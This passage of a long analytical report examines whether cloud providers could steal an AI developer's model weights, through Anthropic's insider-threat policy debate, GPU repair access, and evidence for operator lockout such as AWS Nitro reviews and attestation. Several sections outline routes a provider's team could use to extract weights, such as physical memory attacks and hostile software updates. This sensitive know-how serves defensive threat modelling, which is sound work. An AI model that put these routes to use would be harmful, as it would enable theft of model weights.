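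In a postscript, Habryka guessed that security had just become worse, because Anthropic had announced that day that Microsoft would host Claude. He understood Microsoft's data centres to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's. If so, attackers much less capable than a provider's own team might get in. He stressed that he was not confident of this and offered little evidence beyond Microsoft's reputation.

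### The replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that Anthropic applies the same protections to every environment that runs its models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said the company had made no exceptions for the providers Habryka named, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka then asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights even if a senior executive ordered it. He agreed that, if so, Anthropic was keeping its commitment. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that an amendment of 14 May 2025, which excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, addressed the concern.

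Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, also held that the amendment excluded this threat from the policy, a point he called separate from Clinton's. Applying the same protections everywhere does not show that they would stop an executive's team, because Anthropic may never have designed them for that. Excluding the threat answers the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it does not make the weights any more secure.

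Karnofsky also doubted that large cloud companies would steal model weights. He did not believe they had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable. At the current level of capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists using a stolen model. Security that stops most opportunistic thieves would contain that danger, and he did not think theft by a large cloud company would add much to it.

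This is a good reason to write a policy that leaves out theft by cloud providers, but a weaker defence of the policy Anthropic had, which named corporate espionage teams. Habryka pointed out that the companies most interested in Claude's weights are other AI developers, and all three providers build their own models.

Another commenter disputed that executives could "just walk up to" a machine and take its data, arguing that being physically near a server is different from having access to its system. The commenter described AWS's Nitro design as typical of any competent provider and cited NCC Group's finding of no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims.

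Habryka conceded that nobody could just walk up and take the weights, but argued that data centre hardware could not yet withstand people with unlimited time and access. He thought a "mildly sophisticated" security team could get the unencrypted weights if it were given a typical rack that runs Claude.

Nitro is a strong defense against an employee who abuses the provider's tools, but a much weaker one against the provider itself. NCC Group asked whether an AWS employee could get around the design. AWS as a company makes the cards, writes the hypervisor and holds the key that signs updates, so it could change the design. Google keeps some human access and CoreWeave's staff can obtain root, so the commenter's claim that other competent providers are equally protected is also too generous.

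### Who counts as an insider

The exclusion depended on a footnote. According to the version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amendment extended this to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it eight days before announcing that the standard was in force.

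The footnote defined a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. It did not specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

Karnofsky thought the word "insider" naturally covered people at partner companies. He argued that defending against anyone with authorised access poses much the same difficulties, and that a company has its own reasons to keep that group small and well vetted. He found support in CISA's definition of insider threats. Google's definition, which includes contractors and business partners, also supports this reading. Karnofsky also found a passage in RAND's report on securing weights that gives company employees only as an example of insiders, but he acknowledged that the report mentions only employees almost everywhere else.

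Habryka asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in security, and reported that none of them read the policy this way. He also consulted chatbots, which agreed with him. Their agreement is weak evidence, but Google's Gemini pointed to a passage of the policy that helps his case. The passage required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". This suggests that Anthropic regarded a provider as an outside party that the standard had to cover.

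He also thought Karnofsky's reading led to absurd results. Anthropic could send its unencrypted weights to the chief executive of a rival, ask the rival not to use them, and still comply, because the rival would now be an insider. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic would still treat a theft as a security incident even if the attacker was outside the standard's scope.

The two readings also cover very different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders under Karnofsky's definition, while he and those he consulted had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky rejected the larger figure. He did not believe that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber the outsiders with such access.

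Habryka and Karnofsky turned out to be counting different groups. Habryka was counting everyone who could physically or digitally reach a machine that processes weights, as the footnote's wording suggests. Karnofsky meant people authorised to access the weights themselves, and said he did not know why the footnote was worded as it was.

This clarification helped Habryka's argument. On Karnofsky's narrower reading, a data centre technician who can touch a server but is not authorised to see the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic had promised to withstand attacks by such a technician. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, although he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought that level of protection unlikely, and the discussion ended there.

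Read literally, the footnote excludes most of the people who could carry out the theft Habryka describes, if "insider" can include a partner's staff. In that case, Anthropic kept its promise, but the promise gave little protection against the companies that hold the weights. If the narrower reading is right, the promise gave much more protection, and whether Anthropic kept it depends on how hard it is to get weights out of a machine by hand.

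Another commenter observed that criminal groups typically break in by taking over an insider's account. If a large share of technical staff count as sophisticated insiders, a standard that leaves such insiders out of the threats it covers may not offer much protection against criminal groups either, even though it is meant to cover them.

Habryka suggested that Anthropic could write an explicit exception for major compute providers, choose a word other than "insider", or at least define the term. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version.

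### What the policy says now

Three months later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), dropping the fixed lists of required controls as too rigid. The new version no longer lists the attackers the company must withstand or defines an insider. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

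Those recommendations are stricter about insider threats than the old standard was. Under them, once AI can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to show that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The controls should apply to employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic therefore accepts that an AI developer's executives can be a threat, but the passage does not mention the cloud provider's executives.

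For theft of weights at that stage, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the second-highest level. It also recommends that developers prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime for the industry. Companies inside the regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined, their agreement would remove Habryka's scenario from the requirements, and nobody would have to build a data centre that is secure against its own owner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps these recommendations.

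The old ambiguity remains in the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes. In February, Anthropic still said its protections covered corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders, whom it defined in the words that Habryka and Karnofsky had argued over. It named physical attacks and compromise of cloud infrastructure among the routes it analyses. But most of the ten controls it listed govern how people use Anthropic's own accounts, devices and networks. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, and privileged users must sign in again every hour. Neither control would apply to a provider's team that took a machine out of its rack.

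Anthropic has redacted some details, so it may have undisclosed protections against providers. According to rud.is, Anthropic says in its August report that no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet keep out sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes off other ways of copying its models' capabilities.

The rewrite has largely removed the promise that Habryka accused Anthropic of breaking, though the technical question is unchanged. Anthropic now commits to describing its protections and reporting changes to them, so a gap it has disclosed is harder to call a broken promise.

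### What a team would have to do

Physical access to a machine allows attacks that a login does not. A provider's team could repeat the 2025 attacks on encrypted memory with a larger budget and better knowledge of the hardware than the original attackers had, and with as many spare machines as it wanted.

The team would still face practical problems. Switching a host off clears its memory, so the team would have to work on a running machine or prepare one before the weights arrived. A GPU's memory sits inside the same package as the chip, with no socket for a probe, although the weights often pass through the host's more accessible main memory first. A very large model may also be spread over several hosts, and the team would need the part on each one.

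Habryka's idea of redirecting a new copy of Claude to a prepared machine avoids much of this, because the team could work in a laboratory, away from colleagues and cameras. On AWS, the machine would need a genuine Nitro Card to receive the key to an encrypted disk, but AWS makes the cards and could supply one.

Google's physical-to-logical controls, which cover the space between a person and the data on a machine, would make a secret visit to the data centre floor harder. The alarmed racks and tamper sensors are good defences against a technician who acts alone. Google's management could order employees to unlock a rack and ignore the alarm, but those employees would then know that something unusual had happened.

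A two-person rule on the data centre floor, such as the one in the draft SL5 standard, forces a thief to find an accomplice. But if both people report to an executive who wants the weights, the executive can supply the accomplice. The rule then mainly adds a witness and does little to prevent the theft. It would protect a tenant better if the second person worked for someone other than the provider.

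Renting space in another company's data centre comes close to this arrangement. The landlord's guards, cameras and entry records are outside the provider's direct control, so the provider's executives would find it harder to erase the traces of a visit. But the landlord's staff can also get near the machines. They would not normally know which host held a particular model, though a provider's employee could tell them. Google adds its own checks in such buildings, which limits what the landlord can do unnoticed.

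An executive might not need physical access, because the company could order its engineers to write an update that copies the weights and its reviewers to approve it. Requiring a second person's approval protects against one dishonest employee, but much less when both people have been ordered to cooperate.

Removing logins still helps when the provider itself is the threat. At a provider whose staff can open a root session, an executive who orders the weights copied needs only one cooperative engineer. At AWS, the executive would need several engineers to get a hostile update through the release pipeline. Confidential computing could make the order even harder to carry out if the AI company holds the keys outside the provider's systems, though physical attacks remain its weak point.

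### Would an executive risk it?

The entrepreneur Max Hodak, who argued with Habryka about this on Twitter, found the idea of Microsoft sending spies into a data centre absurd. He wrote that if Microsoft were caught, the damage to its market value would far exceed anything it could gain.

Habryka answered with a hypothetical calculation in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing Anthropic's weights raised Microsoft's chance of having it by 10 percentage points. The theft would then be worth about 3% of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1). If the chance of getting caught was 10%, the theft would pay on average as long as exposure cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value. Habryka agreed that the theft looked like a bad bet at the time, but thought it could become attractive within months.

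Exposure could easily cost more than that. A cloud provider's other customers rely on it not to take their data, so exposure would hurt its whole cloud business, not just its AI products. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic, so they would bear part of any loss the theft caused it.

Hodak also rejected the idea that a company would decide whether to steal weights based on expected value. He argued that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, perhaps under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, and that executives would go to prison while receiving only a small share of the company's gain. Habryka replied that executives under pressure do sometimes commit felonies. He gave the example of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests although, as far as he could tell, it had much less to gain.

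The chance of getting caught depends heavily on how many people know. If each of *n* participants independently has a probability *q* of exposing the plan, the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 5%, only two people can take part before the risk passes the 10% in Habryka's example. With *q* at 1%, ten can. These values are illustrative, and a careful executive would lower *q* by choosing loyal people and hiding the purpose from most of them. Even so, controls that a company could override are still useful, because each one that takes another person's help to override makes the secret harder to keep.

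Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a warning against relying on this too much, because it stayed secret for years. Outside researchers helped expose it by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. An AI company has no comparable way to inspect a provider's data hall without the provider's cooperation.

The legal deterrent also disappears if a government orders the provider to hand over a tenant's data, since refusing might be illegal. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox makes an exception for such demands. An executive under such an order would not need a motive to steal, and the staff who helped would have less reason to expose the plan.

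## Do GPU failures require staff to enter the host?

Repair is the routine reason for giving a provider's staff access to hosts that hold model weights. AI hardware breaks often, and if every failure required an engineer to access the host, a provider that removed that access would have to leave much of its fleet idle.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the best-known failure count, from Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 model. The job ran on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. The GPUs had to work in step, so one faulty GPU could stop all the others. Meta attributed about 78% of the stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. But the job needed "significant manual intervention" only three times, and more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training.

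The 419 interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs work out to about 0.00047 per GPU per day. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 interruptions a day, or one every half hour.

Meta's figures describe how the training job recovered, not how the broken machines were repaired. If software moves a job to a spare server within minutes, the job has recovered automatically, even if a technician spends the next day repairing the original server. That repair usually doesn't require the weights, although restarting the job does.

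### Failure rates on newer hardware

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The paper gives a much higher rate for 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes, so the smaller job's rate does not simply scale up with the number of GPUs.

*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a Korean cluster of 504 Blackwell B200 GPUs. *SIGMA* (Microsoft Research, 2025) reports an average of 5.52 disruptions a day when Microsoft first deployed more than 1,600 accelerators of a new type, which it does not name.

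| Source | Fleet | Failures per GPU per day | Failures per day at that rate on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 H100s | 0.00047 | 47 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs (assuming eight per server) | 0.00029 | 29 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 100,000 GPUs | 0.0008 | 80 |
| Lablup | 504 B200s | 0.0006 | 61 |
| *SIGMA* | Over 1,600 new accelerators, first months | 0.0034 | About 340 |

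These operators define failure differently. Lablup's 17 failures include five problems, such as slow performance, that Meta might not have counted. Still, nothing in the table suggests that newer hardware has made failures rare. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, faulty GPU processors fell from the top cause of interruptions to the fourth after Meta began aggressively isolating misbehaving GPUs, but GPU memory became the top cause, at 23%. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a production study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

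Recovery from GPU failures can be slow when people handle it. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of logs, up to May 2024, from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, which means about seven minutes of downtime per server per day. But one server was out of use for 23 hours after a fault in a GPU's control processor, although it needed only a reboot. In another case, a memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring had prompted anyone to reset the GPU.

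### How much recovery is already automatic

Microsoft's new accelerators were a hard test for automation because many of their faults had no documented error code. In March 2025, jobs recovered from 43% of hardware failures without human help. By July, they recovered from 98%, and the average recovery time had fallen from 2.5 hours to under ten minutes.

Reflection AI trains open models on clusters supplied by outside providers. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 99 recorded failures in one large training run. Software resolved 89 of them, and a person restored the service in two cases where automatic recovery failed. Recovery was interrupted in seven more, and the records do not show how the last one ended. The people who stepped in during the run sometimes had to stop a program that kept crashing, or mark a server as faulty when the software was too slow to do so. A tenant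 can do both without the provider's staff logging in.

Lablup had less success with a system that automatically retried failed jobs. Training resumed in only 4 of 12 series of attempts, and the others failed mostly because restarting could not fix the underlying software or network problem. Median downtime was 1.9 hours for the four automatic recoveries and 3.3 hours for 17 manual ones, though these samples are small. The slowest manual recovery took 53 hours, and Lablup attributes such delays to failures at night and on weekends.

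A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 47 interruptions a day would need a person to intervene about once every three days at Meta's rate of three interventions in 419 interruptions. At Reflection AI's rate, it would need one to five interventions a day, depending on how one counts the interrupted recoveries. A provider could easily find a second person to approve each intervention. But if an engineer opened an eight-hour session for every failure, the length of access CoreWeave grants after a tenant's approval, about 16 sessions would be open at any moment.

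People are also too slow to handle failures in the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a synchronous job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, such restarts leave only 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% by letting most of the cluster continue while the affected part restarts. An engineer who needed an hour to investigate each failure would fall further behind with each one. High failure rates are therefore a better argument for automation than for giving staff access.

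GPU clouds already compete on automated repair. CoreWeave advertises up to 98% effective training time in a benchmark on 1,024 GPUs in *What Comes Next*, and Nscale promises in *The GPU fleet that fixes itself* to return hardware to service "in hours rather than days". These are marketing claims, but they suggest that customers pay for automated repair.

Even with automation, staff could still compromise a host through the software deployed to it. Reflection AI, for example, runs a health-checking program on every GPU server, and a dishonest engineer at a provider could tamper with a program like this.

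### What each repair needs

Repairs differ in the access they require and in whether the tenant's data has to be there.

| Repair | Access needed | Must the tenant's data be present? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the program on the same host | The tenant's control of its own job | Yes, but only the tenant's software handles it |
| Reset a GPU or reboot the host | A restart command | No |
| Restart the job on another host | Scheduling software and a spare host | On the spare, not on the faulty host |
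| Run standard diagnostics | Error records, or test software on an empty host | No |
| Update firmware | An automated update or the BMC | No |
| Reseat or replace a part | Physical access | No, though a drive may still hold it |
| Debug a fault that appears only under the tenant's load | The tenant's job running on the faulty hardware | Usually |

Some failures need only a restart on the same hardware, which the tenant can perform itself. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that these make up 23% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

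NVIDIA's driver reports GPU faults as numbered codes, which repair software can match to an action. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) lists which faults leave the contents of GPU memory intact. After an invalid memory access, the weights survive and only the program has to restart. An error in two bits of memory at once requires a GPU reset, and the weights are lost from that GPU. Engineers do not always agree on the repair. For a memory error that the hardware has confined to one program, *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving* prescribes a reset, while Lablup only restarts the program. Both repairs can be done with a fixed command, without anyone seeing the data.

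The tenant may even be able to restart the hardware. *CoreWeave*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that CoreWeave gives very large customers access to the BMCs of their own machines through a restricted gateway.

Moving a job to another host requires spare machines, which are the main cost of delaying the repair. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large job would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures, costing over $1 million a month in their example. Microsoft kept about 3% of its accelerators in reserve. Lablup's cluster had only three spare servers out of 63, and other work often occupied them, which could delay the restart of a large job. A provider short of spares has a stronger reason to send someone to the broken host immediately.

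Diagnostics mostly rely on records of how the hardware behaves. Meta's tool for finding a faulty server checks which GPUs have stopped responding to the others or are slowing them down. Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. It needs less than a megabyte of records per GPU and does not need the weights.

Firmware updates don't require a login either. While training Llama 3, Meta automatically upgraded firmware and the Linux kernel, which interrupted the run at least once a day.

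People will have to reseat and replace parts until robots can. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. The technician needs to know which part to change, but doesn't need an account on the host. CoreWeave's software can do much of this diagnosis from error reports. If several trays of GPUs connected to one switch port report errors, it attributes the errors to the switch. If an error follows a tray to a new position, it attributes the error to the tray or its cables.

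Large racks complicate this kind of repair. An NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in trays of four, so a technician replacing one tray may be working beside 17 others that still have weights in memory. Clearing the weights from the whole rack first would protect them better, but it would idle the 68 working GPUs in the other trays.

### Draining, wiping, repairing and testing

When a health check fails, software marks the host as faulty so that no new work starts on it. The software then drains the host by letting current jobs finish or moving them elsewhere. A large training job has usually crashed by this point, so there may be nothing to wait for, but draining a shared server like those in Delta can take hours.

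The host should be wiped next, before anyone works on it. A restart and a GPU reset clear the memory, but the drives must be erased or encrypted separately. Nanos and colleagues describe how CoreWeave starts a host from the network in a clean state after a repair or a change of tenant, before another tenant can use it. This protects the next tenant, but protecting the current tenant from repair staff requires wiping the host before the repair. Starting from the network also does not by itself erase a drive. NVIDIA's infrastructure controller has a suitable cleanup routine for departing tenants, which a provider could also run before repairs.

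Reflection AI's system then tries the simplest repair first, either a reboot or a power cycle depending on the fault, and hands the machine to the vendor if necessary. It also counts how often each machine fails, with a limit of two failures for each health check.

Microsoft automated the handover of broken servers from its training team to its Azure cloud team. Azure staff used to check each reported fault by hand before removing the machine. Now the training team's software opens a ticket with the diagnostic data attached, and Azure's software accepts the diagnosis, removes the physical host and lets the virtual machine move to a healthy one. The average time to bring a server back fell from 116 hours to 12. A provider might want to check a diagnosis that comes from an outside customer rather than its own team, but it could do so on a drained machine.

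Reflection AI stress-tests a host's GPUs, processor and the connections between them for two to two and a half hours before returning it to work. It also tests whole racks when it accepts a new cluster of NVIDIA's GB300 systems. Nanos and colleagues recommend running test jobs across several hosts at once, because many faults appear only when the GPUs and their connections heat up and cool down together. An artificial job can reproduce this heating and cooling without any of the tenant's data. Work can still be delayed after a host passes its tests. After one hardware replacement at Lablup's cluster, nobody renewed the GPU licences, and the software could not restart a job for hours.

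Operators publish far less about what happens to the broken parts. Manufacturers commonly want them back under warranty, and once returned, the parts are outside the control of both the provider and the tenant. A GPU is a fairly small risk because its memory loses its contents without power, but drives are more worrying. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that put solid-state drives into a read-only mode, with serious errors. Such a drive may be impossible to overwrite while still holding files that someone could read.

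If the tenant encrypted the failed drive and the key is stored elsewhere, the provider can safely return the drive. Otherwise the provider should destroy it, even if this means paying for the replacement. For this reason, some server makers sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives. The manufacturer may also ask for diagnostic files. Error counters are harmless, but a copy of the GPU's memory could contain weights.

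### Faults that need the tenant's workload

The best technical case for live debugging is silent data corruption, in which a GPU calculates wrongly without reporting an error. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of such faults at ByteDance, found that a defective GPU may pass general stress tests and fail only on particular training data. ByteDance's diagnostic system, which has dealt with 40 incidents, therefore replays the exact job and input that triggered the fault.

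AWS handles difficult faults by reproducing them on separate hardware. That would not work well here because the defect is in one particular chip. An engineer could move the chip to a laboratory, but would still need the tenant's data, and probably its weights, to reproduce the fault.

Corrupted or invalid numbers also interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and finding the causes took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped to enormous values. Engineers worked out which server had held those parameters and tested it. Meta later built a tool that runs the same training steps repeatedly on a server and compares the results.

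These investigations need the weights but not the provider's staff. Meta and ByteDance debugged their own models, and an AI company that rents its servers could run the same replay on the suspect host and tell the provider only which GPU to remove. The company would need the skill to do this and enough information about the hardware, which can be hard to get. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), by two NVIDIA engineers, lists the "invisible" state of the underlying machines among the main difficulties of running large rented fleets.

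The provider also doesn't have to learn why a particular chip fails. Meta traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. If each server on that job held eight GPUs, the seven were under 0.2% of the total, and replacing them would have cost little. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large jobs. Many exclusions happened because operators suspected a server was slow.

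New hardware is a more serious obstacle, since a provider cannot discard a whole generation of machines. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the copper connections in NVIDIA's first 72-GPU Blackwell racks were still unreliable after extensive testing, and that the tools for diagnosing them were poor. No one had yet completed a large training run on these racks. When a fault has no known signature, automation has no pattern to match, and experts have to examine logs and measurements.

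But a flaw that affects many machines is also easier to reproduce on one that holds no secrets. Microsoft's experience also suggests that the worst period can be short. Its automatic recovery rate doubled in the first month after it introduced automated detection, and it used language models to search for unknown faults and write new detection rules. A provider could allow staff closer access while it tests a new type of machine, then withdraw that access before loading any valuable weights. This would not catch every fault, because ByteDance found that silent corruption often begins later, as chips age.

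Faults that appear only at full scale are the hardest to reproduce. Lablup and four other organisations, including NVIDIA's Korean branch and the storage company VAST Data, investigated a storage slowdown that affected jobs on 60 servers but had not shown up in tests on two to four. Reproducing it outside production would have required a separate system of about 480 GPUs. NVIDIA's engineers provided hardware expertise and helped with driver-level diagnosis. A strict lockout could make such outside help difficult.

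All five organisations worked from a shared set of measurements, such as how long requests waited in a queue. A tenant could send measurements like these to a manufacturer without giving the manufacturer's engineers a login. If the engineers needed to watch the machines directly, the tenant could replace its weights with random numbers and run the same job. The traffic and heat should be similar enough to reproduce many faults, though not silent corruption that depends on exact values.

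Some support work is harder to do without access to the host. CoreWeave expects its bare-metal support engineers to develop "a deep understanding of customer workloads", and Google still lets a few low-level teams open shells on production machines for its most complex problems. Engineers often don't know in advance what they are looking for, and having the tenant relay every command will slow them down. For a company losing thousands of GPU-hours to an unexplained fault, a supervised session may be worth the risk. The tenant would grant this access as an exception, for one fault on named machines, and the failure rates don't justify making it permanent.

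## Can a tenant check that operators are locked out?

A provider that repairs its machines without logging in to them still has to convince its tenants that nobody can log in. A tenant cannot check this itself, because its software runs the same way whether or not someone at the provider can read the host's memory. It needs evidence from the provider or from an outsider to whom the provider has given access.

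A provider's promise is the weakest evidence that operators are locked out. A contract is somewhat better because the provider can be penalized if the promise is false. An outside audit checks whether the provider follows its own written rules, and an outside design review assesses whether the system would keep operators out if built as described. Logs show the tenant when staff used their access, but the provider writes the logs. Attestation of the host is stronger than any of these because it identifies the software that is running. The tenant also needs to know what that software does, so the best evidence combines attestation with published software that anyone can inspect.

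### AWS's promise and contract

AWS names EC2, its key management service and three others as examples of services where its operators have no technical means of accessing customer data. Its storage service S3, where a tenant might well keep weights, is not among the examples. To control access to other systems, AWS relies on narrow permissions, monitoring and multi-person approval of sensitive operations, much as Google does. Tenants can encrypt their S3 data with a key that AWS says it cannot use without their authorisation.

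In May 2023 AWS added its claim about EC2 to the service terms for all customers (AWS, 2023). AWS states there that it has "no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" for reading, copying or changing a customer's content on a Nitro instance or on an encrypted volume attached to one. It kept the same wording when it updated the terms in May 2026 (AWS, 2026).

A company's lawyers would probably not approve such an unqualified statement unless its engineers had convinced them it was true. But a tenant can sue only over a breach it has discovered, and damages would not get the weights back. The clause also describes the system in the present tense and does not itself require AWS to warn tenants before changing the design.

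AWS's terms give tenants no way to inspect the hardware themselves. EC2 customers waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* mentions one product, Outposts, that puts Nitro-based hardware in the customer's own building. The terms still forbid the customer to reverse-engineer that hardware, and generally only people AWS has designated or authorised may open or repair it.

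### The NCC Group review

The main outside evidence for AWS's claim is NCC Group's design review. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, dates the start of the work to the last quarter of 2022, when AWS commissioned it. NCC Group published the result on 3 May 2023. It examined seven claims, which Liguori lists in English:

1. No employee can log in to the underlying host.
2. No administrative interface can reach customers' content on the host.
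3. No employee can reach customers' content on the host's own storage or on encrypted volumes.
4. No employee can reach encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Administrative interfaces always require authentication and authorisation.
6. AWS always logs the use of these interfaces.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can deploy code directly onto them.

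Redford and Kuan interviewed several of AWS's senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer. AWS also shared screens with them, and they read internal design documents on an AWS system without taking copies. AWS had redacted parts of the document describing the pipeline that deploys Nitro's software. The discussions and analysis took several weeks, with planning and further review spread over several months.

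The reviewers accepted a claim only if the design itself ensured it. They concluded that Nitro's architecture fully supported all seven of AWS's claims, and found no gaps "as a matter of design" that would compromise them.

Redford and Kuan's finding that AWS operators cannot get in depends on AWS having built what its engineers described. They ran no hands-on tests and did not examine in depth how AWS had implemented any component. Their review excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, physical security, and a general assessment of the services that control EC2. They state that they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the running system matches the design.

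That is still useful because many security failures come from design flaws, such as a forgotten emergency account or an interface that returns more than it should. Experienced reviewers with access to the lead engineer are well placed to notice these flaws. Redford and Kuan looked for other ways in and found none.

The review is weakest on the seventh claim. Redford and Kuan are confident that even a malicious Nitro developer couldn't get hostile code through, partly because of the incentives of everyone with authority. Those incentives offer little protection against a bribed engineer or a management that wants the weights. The partly redacted document also covered this route of attack.

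Redford and Kuan assessed the system as AWS presented it at the time. They explicitly give no assurance about later technical changes, or about policy changes that AWS might choose to make or be forced to make, for example by a government order. AWS has since introduced its Blackwell servers, Mantle and the Nitro Isolation Engine.

AWS does not appear to have published an outside review of operator access newer than NCC Group's. In June 2026 Wilson told an audience that claims without assurance are "veneer security", then listed four items as independent validation. Only the NCC Group review came from outside AWS, and the others were two of AWS's own white papers and its service terms.

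In September 2026, AWS announced that NATO had cleared AWS services for information marked NATO Restricted, the alliance's lowest classification level, after an evaluation by Spain's cryptology centre, the CCN (Stanciuc, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*, 2026). A government evaluation is good evidence of general security, but an AI company would need to see the CCN's findings to know whether the evaluators tested what AWS's own staff can reach.

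### What instance attestation measures

AWS (2025) introduced EC2 instance attestation, which checks the contents of a tenant's own instance. The tenant builds a machine image, the file from which an instance starts, and gets a reference measurement of its contents. AWS's key service can then withhold the key to the weights unless NitroTPM's measurement of the running instance matches the reference.

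However, the feature checks the tenant's image, not the host beneath it. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists the registers that hold the measurements. Three identify the tenant's image by recording its startup program, the settings passed to that program and the rules on which signatures to accept. Two others would normally record the earliest startup code, which AWS controls, but AWS fills them with constant values so that it can update the code without breaking tenants' checks. A tenant therefore cannot tell from these two registers whether that code has changed.

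The signed document also contains the time and an identifier for the hypervisor, but no measurement of the hypervisor or of the firmware on the Nitro Cards. According to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, the root of trust lies within Nitro, and the chain of certificates ends at an authority that AWS runs. Because the hypervisor signs the document, a hypervisor altered to include a command for reading memory could presumably go on signing documents that look normal. Instance attestation therefore relies on AWS to vouch for its own system, whereas Intel or AMD vouches for the hardware in the confidential virtual machines described earlier.

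AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* asserts that AWS staff have no access to the host. It offers attestable images as a way for tenants to keep out their *own* staff, not as proof of AWS's good behaviour. This is useful because an AI company's engineers may be a greater danger to its weights than AWS's are.

Attestation could show more on Bedrock, where AWS itself builds the image. If AWS gave a model's developer the reference measurements and let the developer's key service control the key's release, the developer could confirm that Mantle's engineers had not added a login. The developer would still have to trust the underlying Nitro system.

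The outside inspection that Saidi announced would show what the Nitro Isolation Engine does, but the engine is only part of the host's software. The inspection would be evidence about a particular host only if AWS also included the engine's fingerprint in something the tenant can check.

### Access logs for customers

Where staff keep some access, tenants can at least ask to see when they use it. Google Cloud (2020) describes Access Transparency, which gives customers of certain services a near-real-time log of "manual targeted accesses" by Google's administrators. Google wrote that such accesses overwhelmingly resulted from customers asking for help, and that its support staff saw only low-sensitivity data, such as the names of storage folders. Customers can compare each entry with their own support tickets, and any entry without a matching ticket would be worth asking Google about.

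The word "targeted" limits what the log covers. An engineer who captured a whole host's memory to study a fault might not be targeting any customer, and Google does not explain how it would classify this. Customers also cannot see Google's separate log of exceptions to its rules on deploying reviewed software so, as at AWS, they cannot see how software is deployed.

An empty access log is weaker evidence than a full one, because it may mean that nobody looked at the data or that someone looked in a way the system doesn't record. A dishonest engineer would have to defeat both the logging and the access controls. AWS says it has separate teams run the two systems for this reason, though the separation is less of an obstacle to executives who control both teams.

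A tenant can partly test the log by opening a support case that requires staff to look at a harmless file, then checking that the access appears promptly and with the right reason. This shows that the log records ordinary work, but not that it would record a theft. Sending a live copy of the log to storage outside the provider's control would help more, because nobody at the provider could later delete an entry from that copy. CoreWeave's feed of access requests could be used for this. According to Nanos and colleagues, CoreWeave also records keystrokes and system calls during staff sessions, and it could stream this more detailed record to tenants instead of supplying it on request.

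### Apple's published software

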